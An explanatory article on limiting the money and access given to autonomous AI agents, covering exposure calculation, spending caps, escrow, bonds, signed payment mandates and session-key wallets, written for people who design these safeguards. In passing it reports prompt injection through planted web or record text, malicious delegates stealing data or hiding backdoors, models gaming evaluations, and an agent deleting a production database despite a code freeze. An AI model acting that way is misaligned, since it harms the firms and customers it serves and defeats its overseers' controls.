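# Graduated delegation limits for autonomous agents that handle money and access

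## What it means to trust an agent partly

Graduated delegation limits restrict how much money, access and freedom of action a person, firm or program gives an autonomous agent, and whoever sets them can widen or narrow them as evidence about the agent comes in. An autonomous agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It searches, fills in forms and calls other services, and in a growing number of cases it also pays, signs or logs in. An agent needs some authority to be of much use, but unlimited authority is rarely sensible, so most of the practical questions are about how much to grant. The methods for answering them come from payments, computer access control and contract practice, and most existed before autonomous agents did.

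Suppose a small firm that sells garden equipment online gives a purchasing agent a budget of $2,000 a month for supplies and services. The firm's customer database is full of duplicate entries and dead addresses, and the purchasing agent finds a data-cleaning agent, run by a seller the firm has never dealt with, that offers to tidy it. The data-cleaning agent would charge a $300 fee and require a further $200 in advance to spend on address look-ups at outside services, as well as read access to the database. The monthly budget is not enough to decide whether to accept, because it limits what the purchasing agent can spend but does not protect the customer list, and a leak of that list could cost the firm far more than $2,000.

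The firm is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. In the proposed deal, the purchasing agent is the delegator, the party that hands over authority or funds, and the data-cleaning agent is the delegate, the party that receives them. The data-cleaning agent is also a counterpart agent because it answers to a different principal. The $200 is entrusted funds, meaning money a delegate can move before anyone has checked its work. Exposure is the most a delegator can lose at a given moment through everything it has handed over. Here it includes the $200, any part of the fee already paid, and any harm that could result from the database access.

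*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a delegate can carry out a task within its stated constraints and in line with the intent behind them. Like trust, authority can be granted in degrees. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for AI agents, contrasts unconditional delegation with several narrower kinds. A delegator can limit the delegate to certain actions or resources, or let it act only under set conditions, such as within one region. The delegator can also limit how many times the authority may be passed on, or require several principals to approve. The garden firm could combine these limits by allowing read access to one table for one week, with no further delegation.

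### Agents that already pay

Consumer agents mostly pay by card, with a person's approval. OpenAI launched a wallet for its agents on November 13, 2026, at first for its Dots personal agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agents pay without access to the user's card details, every purchase requires a security check, and card protections for eligible disputes still apply. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with something like a fingerprint scan, though OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks the approval step will and should disappear, since an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". Visa and OpenAI are already preparing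 for that, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules, and agents could eventually buy without a manual checkout each time.

Agents are also marketed to small businesses. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which a maker of granola bars gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent buys the advertising, images, music and script. The video is a promotional demonstration, but the arrangement is close to the garden firm's.

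Agents that pay without a person approving each purchase often use a blockchain, a ledger of balances and transfers that many computers keep in matching copies and update by a common procedure, so that no single bank has to run it. Whoever holds the secret key to an address on the ledger can sign transfers from it, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that in conventional finance, a software agent must get through account opening, identity checks and the allocation of liability before it can act as a counterparty. Public ledgers already let software-controlled addresses transact. Agents usually pay in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer pegs it to a currency such as the dollar, and each transaction carries a small fee called gas.

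A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that holds and releases assets by fixed rules. Once two parties have paid into one, neither can take the money out except as the code allows, which makes it a cheap substitute for a trusted middleman. But the code works only on data that reaches the ledger, so some person or service has to report whether the customer records are clean, and a false report releases the money just as a true one would. Normally no bank can reverse a completed transfer, and a bug in the code can let an attacker empty the contract.

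The most widely used blockchain protocol for agent payments is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a paid resource, receives the price and terms in reply, and signs an authorisation for the transfer. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

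These counts greatly overstate the trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop, and a further 63.8% as transfers inside a cluster of linked wallets. Because the facilitator covers the gas, an operator can produce millions of payments for next to nothing. The genuine trade was worth somewhere between $187,861, the amount they could trace to a service they could name, and about $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove was manufactured. Agents do spend money unsupervised, but mostly in sums so small that no single payment requires much trust, unlike a $200 advance to a stranger.

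Most firms have not gone that far. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. Most of the agents they found were internal productivity agents or tightly restricted customer-facing ones, and few firms deliberately connected agents to one another.

### Three relations

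Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an agent with a job to do. The purchasing agent could do the job itself, give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. The choice affects who controls the software that does the job, whose interests it serves, and whom the firm can pursue if it loses money.

The firm has a great deal of control over its own purchasing agent. It writes the instructions, sets the permissions, can keep logs and can switch the agent off, although a firm that rents its agent from a supplier can see less of the underlying model. The agent may still fail to pursue what the firm wants, even with no rival owner behind it. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they note that a badly specified goal can lead a system to score well through a loophole, and that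 models in controlled tests have tailored their behaviour to an evaluation. Legal recourse is weaker than control, because the firm cannot sue its own software and, as Gong stresses, the legal principal remains a person or an institution. The firm may have a claim against someone else, but Wagman finds no rule that divides the loss among the user, the model provider, the merchant, the platform and the payment company when an agent spends within its limit but against its user's wishes.

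If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to clean the data, the same firm still governs both and can stop both, and any loss the sub-agent causes stays inside the firm. But the purchasing agent now writes the instructions instead of the firm, so it passes on any misunderstanding along with the task. Reid and colleagues add that running copies of one agent share its flaws, so ten sub-agents can make the same mistake, and a check by another copy may be of little use. The standard safeguard is attenuation, which means passing on authority no wider than one's own. For example, a sub-agent that corrects addresses needs to read the address table but doesn't need a purchasing budget.

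The firm has much less control over the seller's data-cleaning agent. It cannot inspect the model, read its instructions or shut it down; it can only withdraw what it has handed over, if there is still time. The seller wants the fee, and possibly the data. The firm's recourse depends on where the two agents meet. A marketplace can bind both sides to common rules, and Reid and colleagues call trust in that setting "mediated". The garden firm's seller is on the open internet, where there is no common authority and they call trust "verified or absent". A reputation registry, a shared record of agents' past conduct, may supply some of the missing evidence.

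The data-cleaning agent may also subcontract to another agent, with which the firm has no agreement. Under the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, the firm therefore holds the seller liable, and the seller seeks recourse from its own supplier. This protects the firm only if the seller is solvent and the firm can find it.

### Error and exploitation

A delegate fails either because it makes a mistake or because its owner sets out to profit at the delegator's expense, and these failures call for different remedies.

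In Wagman's example of plain error, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The garden firm's equivalent would be a data-cleaning agent that merges the records of two customers who share a name.

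Manipulation by outsiders belongs with error, because the delegate's owner gains nothing from it. An attacker plants instructions where the agent will read and follow them, such as on a web page or, for the garden firm, in the address field of a customer record. Tomašev and colleagues call these "agent traps". Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for any program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid credentials.

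Deliberate exploitation starts with the delegate or its owner. Tomašev and colleagues write that a malicious delegate might, among other things, steal the data it received for the task, return subtly corrupted results, or complete the work properly but hide a backdoor in it for later use. A delegate hired to clean a database could do the job perfectly and keep a copy to sell.

Better instructions, tests on sample data and narrower permissions reduce error but do little against a competent thief, who will pass the tests. Penalties can deter a seller who is considering theft, but they reduce error only by giving the agent's owner a reason to test it better. An agent that gets one address in a hundred wrong will probably do so whether the job is worth $50 or $5,000, whereas a dishonest seller may do fifty small jobs faultlessly and cheat once a job is large enough to make it worthwhile. Past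 performance is therefore better evidence about error than about exploitation. Manipulation shares features with both, since the attacker also looks for large stakes but a penalty on the delegate does not fall on the attacker.

Researchers disagree about how well penalties work on agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to create "powerful economic incentives" for agents to behave reliably. Reid and colleagues argue that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. Both can be right if the penalty falls on the person or company behind the agent, who can change the software and wants to avoid losing money. If nobody can identify that party, deterrence has to depend on collateral the delegate has already posted.

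A delegator often cannot tell afterwards what caused a failure. Corrupted records look the same whether a poor model, a planted instruction or sabotage corrupted them. Tomašev and colleagues give this as a reason to demand records that an auditor can check. It is also a reason to prefer limits that hold whatever the cause.

### Five mechanisms

Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which make a failure less likely, from recovery controls, which limit the consequences once one has started. When money is involved, a mechanism can also change who bears the loss.

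A cap is a limit on amount, number or rate that something outside the agent enforces, such as a bank, a card network or wallet software. Companies have long put similar limits on purchasing cards and on what an employee may sign for. A cap reduces the size of a loss but has little effect on its likelihood. The ruined holiday, for example, stayed within its $5,000 budget. Some payment systems also use mandates, which are signed records of what the user has approved an agent to buy and within which limits.

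Staged permissions give a delegate more access as it proves itself. They combine the probation period of ordinary employment with the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The data-cleaning agent might start with fifty invented records, move on to a thousand real ones with the names removed, and only then see the rest. Early failures are small because the delegate has little access, and later ones are less likely because incompetent delegates don't advance, though one that plans to exploit its access can behave well until the last stage.

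A delegate's reversible actions include working on a copy, drafting an email for someone else to send, and making a booking that the firm can cancel. Database backups and card chargebacks are precedents. Reversibility reduces the loss from a failure to the residual loss, which is the harm that remains after everything that can be undone or repaired has been. A chargeback can also move the loss to the merchant. The garden firm can discard a badly cleaned copy of its database, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer list to the seller.

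In escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the payment until the agreed conditions are met, as has long been common in property sales. This reduces what the delegator loses on undelivered work and discourages sellers from vanishing, since they gain nothing by doing so before the money is released. It also protects an honest seller against a client who will not pay. Escrow suits the $300 fee but not the $200 for look-ups, which the data-cleaning agent has to spend before there is any work to check.

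A bond is an asset that the delegate locks up and loses, wholly or partly, if it fails in an agreed way. Taking the bond is called slashing. Builders post performance bonds on the same principle. A bond shifts loss from the delegator to the delegate, and it makes cheating less likely if the delegate would lose more than it could gain. Tomašev and colleagues sketch a version for agents in which the delegate posts a bond before starting, and the work counts as done unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. A panel of people or agents rules on whatever the code cannot settle. For the garden firm, a $500 bond would cover the look-up money and some of the cost of a botched job, but it might not deter a dishonest seller from taking the customer list, which could be worth $500 or more to them.

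## Working out what could be lost

Before the garden firm chooses a cap or a bond, it needs to know how much its agents could lose. It can work out most of this without knowing how reliable they are, because the possible loss depends on what an agent can do and how long it could keep doing it.

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this formula to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars it can reach. The probability is the hardest to estimate, since harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods. The three factors also rise together, because an attack that makes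 an agent misbehave may also suppress the alarms and widen the agent's access, so multiplying their averages understates the expected loss. In a simulation of customer-service agents with illustrative numbers, this method gave $838 per session, when the true figure was $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000. Limits exist for sessions like these, so the calculation below estimates the most an agent could lose and leaves out the probability.

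### The calculation

1. List every asset and permission the agent holds, including those it has no reason to use.
2. For each one, find the largest loss that a single action could cause.
3. Multiply that loss by the number of actions the agent can take in an hour, and by the hours until someone notices and stops it. If a cap on the total allows less, use the cap.
4. Add open commitments, which are sums the agent has already bound its principal to pay.
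5. Add any further authority the agent has passed to sub-agents.
6. Add the losses of other agents that run on the same model and could fail at the same moment.

The list should cover everything the agent is able to do, including what its instructions forbid. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production, but nothing in the software enforced it. Agents also make mistakes when nobody misleads them. In the experiments in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted misleading cues, but in some runs the agent never read them. When the unread cue was about authority, the agent still made the corresponding mistake, such as paying the wrong party, in 7.1% of runs.

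Unused permissions belong on the list too. Nagaraj and Lee compare them to undrawn credit, which banks count towards exposure because borrowers tend to draw on it when they are in trouble.

Access keys are easy to overlook because they do not look like money. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company's agent was reconciling the accounting ledger when it met a corrupted entry. It kept trying to repair the entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Each call cost only about $3, so a limit on single payments would not have prevented the loss. No attacker was involved in that case, but thieves can run up such bills too. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts the cost to victims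 of stolen model credentials at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a higher figure for the worst cases.

Suppose the garden firm caps each purchase at $50, its agent can make 200 purchases an hour, and nobody looks at the account for six hours. The firm could lose 50 × 200 × 6 = $60,000. Adding a cap of $300 a day, enforced outside the agent, reduces this to $300, which a malfunctioning agent would use up in less than two minutes. The daily cap resets, so the possible loss still depends on when the failure starts and how long it lasts.

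| Limits in force | Time until someone stops the agent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase | 6 hours | $60,000 |
| $50 per purchase | 1 hour | $10,000 |
| $50 per purchase, $300 per day | 6 hours within one day | $300 |
| $50 per purchase, $300 per day | 6 hours, running past midnight | $600 |
| $50 per purchase, $300 per day | 30 days | $9,000 |

Detection time depends on the kind of failure. A burst of 200 orders may set off an alert, but a small overcharge probably won't. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud against agents that spend money, gives the example of a genuine seller that delivers the service but charges 30% above its listed price. There is no attack to detect, so the overcharging continues until somebody compares the payments with the price list. A firm that reconciles its accounts monthly should use a month as the detection time for that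 kind of loss.

A long gap also makes a failure more likely. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if each action has a probability *h* of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* actions is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is one in a thousand, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the 1,200 purchases the agent can make in six hours will do harm.

Stopping the agent does not cancel what it has already agreed to. A $40-a-month subscription is within a $50 cap, but a twelve-month minimum term commits the firm to $480. Signed payment authorisations that nobody has yet submitted also count towards the possible loss.

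Sub-agents increase the total that could be lost if they can spend money in addition to what their parent can spend. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than the scope and budget at that point in the chain allow, if each agent passes on no more scope and budget than it has left and the system updates the budget before each action. Ten sub-agents that share one $300 allowance can lose $300 in total, but they can lose $3,000 if the purchasing agent gives each of them its own $300 allowance.

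### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model tend to fail together, for instance after a faulty update. This is called correlated failure, and it is a reason to add up the limits of all ten agents when ten copies are running. The total would be overcautious if their failures were independent, since all ten would hardly ever fail on the same day.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents failed on the same task, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Such overlap makes a second copy a much weaker safety check. If each copy fails on one task in ten, both would fail on one task in a hundred if their failures were independent, but on more than nine in a hundred with a 90% overlap.

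Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but they detected no further reduction when that model came from another vendor. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure for ten agents on a mix of models, calculated from the correlations between different models, was about 2.2.

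The firm should therefore add up the possible losses in full across agents that share a model. It should not reduce the total because agents use different models unless it has measured how often those models fail together on its own tasks.

### When the loss is not a sum of money

The calculation is harder for the data-cleaning agent's access to the customer database. Suppose the agent's credentials let it read all 5,000 customer records. All of them are then exposed, and detection time hardly matters because a program can copy that many rows in seconds.

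Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed records into dollars, and that setting one only hides a value judgement. They therefore set separate limits for financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches. A later gain can offset a financial loss but can't undo a leak, and they prove that no amount of detection or rollback can replace prevention for such irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action, which is true when data is copied in seconds but not when an export has to wait for a person's approval.

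The firm can still estimate some of the loss. It can count the records, list the fields the agent can read, and work out the cost of notifying customers, restoring altered entries and taking legal advice. Its contracts may specify penalties. But the firm has no sound basis for estimating how likely the seller is to keep a copy, what a buyer would do with it, or how many customers would leave. Part of the harm would also fall on customers and would not appear in the firm's accounts.

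The firm needs the missing probability even to decide how much to spend on protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result by the economists Gordon and Loeb to agents. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. If notifying customers would cost the firm $2 each, or $10,000 in all, then counting only that cost, a 1% chance of a leak would justify spending at most $37 on protection, and a 20% chance at most $740. The firm has no good way to choose between those two probabilities. A log of what the agent read would at least show afterwards how far a leak could have spread.

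Reducing the number of records is usually easier than valuing them. If the firm gives the agent a file with 500 addresses and no names or order histories, the exposure is 500 addresses, whatever an address is worth.

### Matching authority to the task

Two jobs with the same exposure may still warrant different amounts of authority, for instance because one is easier to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, February 2026) ties authority to features of the task. It lists eleven, including criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), reversibility, verifiability (how hard it is to check the result and how many resources it takes) and contextuality (how much sensitive background the delegate needs).

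An agent with a safety certificate or a good reputation score could hold standing permissions for routine work that is low in criticality and easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when a task required it and only until the task ended, with a person's approval where appropriate. Delegators would also hand over only work whose result somebody can verify, and would split anything else into smaller pieces until somebody could verify each one. Under these rules, the garden firm could let an agent check at any time whether a postcode exists, but would give it access to the customer table for only one job at a time.

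The delegate's record also matters. Low-trust agents would face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. Tomašev and colleagues treat reputation as a public history and trust as a threshold that each delegator sets for a given task, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still not qualify for a critical task. For long delegation chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

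This proposal is untested. It includes no formula for turning criticality into a dollar cap, and no reputation score at which oversight can safely stop. Relaxing both controls for a trusted agent multiplies the possible loss, because less oversight means slower detection. With no daily cap, if the firm doubles the agent's purchase cap to $100 and checks the account once a day instead of every six hours, its exposure rises from $60,000 to $480,000.

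### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a more formal way to set the boundary. A delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, because its principal has authorised them in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it is what the user asked for, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it.

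In one example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may hold a fare and draft a notification if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare difference is no more than $200. It asks about an increase close to that cap, and it may not change an international itinerary without approval.

An agent often has to infer from text whether the conditions hold, so it cannot be certain. In the probabilistic version of the envelope, it may take an action *a* only if

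Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Correcting a customer's postcode might require 80% confidence, for example, and sending out the customer table 99%. Armesto and Kolb add that sequences of actions need limits of their own. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, yet forbid the same person to do both for one payment. The 1,200 purchases in the earlier example raise the same problem, since every one of them was within the $50 cap.

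The threshold protects the firm only if the agent's confidence is roughly right. Suppose a seller falsely claims on its web page that the garden firm has cleared it to receive customer data. The purchasing agent believes this and estimates a 99.5% probability that all four conditions hold. This exceeds the 99% threshold, so the agent sends the table without asking. Raising the threshold to 99.4% would not stop it. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence in each of 200 decisions should make about one mistake, but if it is right only 90% of the time, it will make about 20. The purchasing agent may also misjudge the severity, treating the transfer as routine data cleaning, and so apply too low a threshold.

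Reid and colleagues list frequent misstatement of confidence as a known weakness of language models. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that the signals behind such estimates "can be miscalibrated or gamed", and report no empirical test of their scheme.

A safer design lets the agent's confidence tighten the delegation limits but never loosen them. Software outside the agent can check that a fare difference is below $200, that a recipient is on an approved list, or that a file has fewer than 500 rows, and none of these checks depends on how sure the agent is. The agent can still stop and ask when unsure, but the exposure calculation should not assume that it will. If the firm's systems had blocked any export of the customer table to an unlisted recipient, the false statement on the seller's page would have made no difference.

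## Setting spending caps that hold

A cap of $300 a day cuts the garden firm's possible loss from $60,000 to $300, but only if something outside the agent enforces it. Many agents contain no limit. Fireblocks, which holds digital assets for businesses, supplies an agent that pays over x402. According to the company's *x402 agent spending controls*, the agent's code doesn't cap the amount or rate of payments, so the agent pays whatever a merchant quotes unless the separate service that signs its payments refuses. Whoever sets a cap therefore has to decide what counts toward it and who keeps track.

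### What to limit

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | One large mistake | Any number of small ones |
| Per period | A burst of payments | A slow loss that recurs every period |
| Per payee | Heavy spending with one seller | The same spending spread over many sellers |
| Per category | Purchases from the wrong kind of business | Bad purchases from the right kind |
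| Lifetime total | Losses above a fixed sum, however long the agent runs | Loss of the whole sum in one day |
| Expiry date | Use of authority that everyone has forgotten | Anything before the date |
| Approval threshold | Large payments that a person would refuse | Payments just below the threshold, and requests approved unread |

Most firms will want several of these limits at once. The garden firm might let its purchasing agent spend up to $50 per purchase by itself, have a person approve anything larger, and cap the total at $300 a day and $2,000 a month.

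The period for a spending cap can follow the calendar or be a rolling window. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* describes a blockchain wallet allowance that resets at the start of each period. If a $300 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $300 just before midnight and another $300 just after. A rolling cap prevents this by counting everything spent in the previous 24 hours. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for controlling agents' spending, uses rolling windows for its daily and weekly caps and the calendar month for its monthly cap.

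With per-payee caps, each added payee raises the total an agent can spend. If each of five suppliers has a $100 budget, the agent can spend $500, and adding a sixth raises that to $600 even though nobody has approved a larger amount. The payments company Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the same rule also limits the total amount or number of payments. It treats replacing one payee with another as an addition, because the new payee has an unspent budget. Dakota also counts payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet made, and applies each one to the period in which it is due.

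Overlapping rules can weaken a spending cap. Under AESP, a payment goes through if any of the agent's active policies permits it, so a generous policy written for emergencies overrides a strict one for daily use. AESP also keeps a separate total for each currency or token, so an agent with a $300 limit in each of two stablecoins can spend $600 in total.

Approval thresholds work only if somebody reads the requests. Wang describes an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, after which the person reviewing them may start approving without looking. AESP does not yet limit the number of requests, but an unanswered request expires after 30 minutes by default, and the payment does not go through. A threshold that produces a few requests a week is probably safer than a lower one that produces dozens a day.

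The simplest way to cap an agent's lifetime spending is to give it a small prepaid balance. Fireblocks recommends funding an agent with its working budget and refilling it on a schedule, because the agent cannot spend money it does not have, even if every other rule is misconfigured. If the refills are automatic, the balance limits spending per period instead of over the agent's lifetime.

### Virtual cards

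A virtual card is a payment card number with no physical card. The issuer, a bank or card company, can create one for a single agent, supplier or purchase, and checks each charge against the customer's rules.

1. The firm opens a card for its purchasing agent and sets the rules, such as $50 per charge, $300 a day, office and garden suppliers only, and expiry on December 31.
2. The agent's checkout software gives the number to a merchant.
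3. The merchant's payment processor sends the issuer a request over the card network. It contains the amount, the merchant's identity and a four-digit code for its type of business.
4. The issuer compares the request with the rules and with what the card has already spent. It approves the charge and sets the money aside, or declines it.
5. The merchant later claims the final amount.

A card can enforce one spending cap across all merchants because each merchant must ask the same issuer for approval, so one running total covers every purchase. A firm that opens ten cards for ten agents loses this advantage unless it also limits the account behind them.

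Some merchants, such as hotels and restaurants, can claim more at step 5 than the issuer approved at step 4. The business code describes the merchant, not the purchase, so a charge from an office supplier could be for gift cards, which are almost as useful to a thief as cash. Declining a charge also does not cancel the contract behind it.

The issuer also cannot compare the basket with what the firm asked for, so it can currently enforce "$50 at a garden supplier" but not "two bags of potting compost". EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework aims to let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely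 exchange today.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts that missing detail into mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. The current version is 0.2.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent needs two mandates to buy something. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, the digital wallet or similar service that releases the means of payment. Each mandate can be open, setting limits before the exact purchase is known, or closed, authorising a particular checkout at a particular price.

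AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits, called constraints, that an open payment mandate can contain. Suppose the garden firm signs one for supplies in December:

- The amount range allows up to $50 per payment.
- The budget allows $300 in all.
- The recurrence constraint allows up to ten payments, on demand. The alternatives are fixed frequencies from daily to annual.
- The allowed payees are two named suppliers.
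- The execution date must fall between December 1 and December 31.

To check the budget, a verifier adds the new payment to all earlier ones under the same mandate. If the agent has already spent $270, a $40 payment fails even though it is below $50. The budget covers the life of the mandate and does not reset, so a monthly allowance needs a new mandate every month. AP2 has no ready-made constraint for limiting the type of merchant or requiring a person's approval above a set amount, but developers can define new constraints.

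Developers should also check the units. AP2 defines the top of the amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its samples sets that value to 100.50. It defines the budget only as a "number" and gives 1000.00 as the sample. If one program writes $300 as 30,000 cents and another reads the figure as dollars, the cap becomes $30,000.

The open checkout mandate can name the permitted merchants and goods. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one without the socks. The same rule would keep a merchant from adding an accessory the user didn't request.

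When no person is present at the time of purchase, AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the following sequence:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model, shows the limits to the user, confirms who the user is, and signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use them.
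3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks one against the other, and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant receives the token and both checkout mandates, checks the basket against the user's limits, and starts the payment.
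7. The payment processor checks the payment mandates again. The agent receives signed receipts from the processor and the merchant.

In the sample data, the user authorises the agent to spend up to $200 at one shop within one hour, and the agent buys shoes for $199. The authorisation is short because AP2 recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which planted text takes over a language model. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, and the protocol requires conventional code, with no language model, to do all the checking. A manipulated agent can still choose a bad product, but it should not be able to exceed the limits.

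### Wallets with limited keys

A session key is a second key to a blockchain account. It has narrower powers than the main key, and the owner gives it to the agent instead. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* describes a version in which the owner's money is held in a smart account, which a smart contract controls.

1. The developer creates a session account for the agent. It holds no money.
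2. The agent's software asks the owner's wallet for a permission, such as 10 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) a day for a month.
3. The wallet displays the amount, period and start date in readable form. The owner accepts the request or, if it allows changes, edits it first.
4. The agent uses the session account to request transfers, and the contract moves the owner's money only within the permission.

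Someone who steals the session key can take up to 10 USDC a day until the owner notices or the month ends. Code on the blockchain enforces this limit, so the limit still holds if an attacker takes over the agent's computer.

A company can instead keep the key with a signing service. Fireblocks does this for x402 payments, with rules on the amount per payment, the total per hour or day, the permitted recipients, and the amount above which a person must approve on a phone. The steps in Coinbase's *x402* show where such rules have to act:

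1. The agent receives the server's price and requests a signature. The signing service checks the caps and signs or refuses.
2. The agent sends the signed payment to the server, which confirms that it is valid, usually with the facilitator's help, and does the work.
3. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server returns the result.

The cap has to be enforced at step 1, because from step 2 onwards other parties hold a signed payment they can submit. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator does not hold the buyer's funds. It also has no reason to know the firm's budget.

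The signature can also authorise more than the final price. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* distinguishes "exact" payments, which charge the quoted amount, from "upto" payments, which set a ceiling for metered services. If the data-cleaning agent signs for up to $5 on a job that usually costs 40 cents, the full $5 should count against the cap until the final charge is known.

### What providers offered by late 2026

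The most useful sources on agents that pay unattended were wallet companies. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* advertises wallets that limit spending per transaction and per session and keep private keys out of the model's reach. The owner sets both limits by hand, and Coinbase's examples are 5 cents per payment and $5 per session. The agent cannot change the limits, but a session limit does little to cap total spending if the agent can start new sessions by itself. Circle, the company behind USDC, offers caps per transaction, day, week and month, and emails the owner a one-time code to confirm any change. A firm whose agent can read that mailbox should have the code sent elsewhere. Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvers for any change to the rules.

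Cloudflare also announced wallets with spending controls, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) found in August that users could only reserve a name.

Card companies were further behind on unattended payments. OpenAI's wallet still required approval, and Visa was still preparing its caps. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies were trying to make their agent protocols work together. Until they do, a limit set in one scheme may not apply in another.

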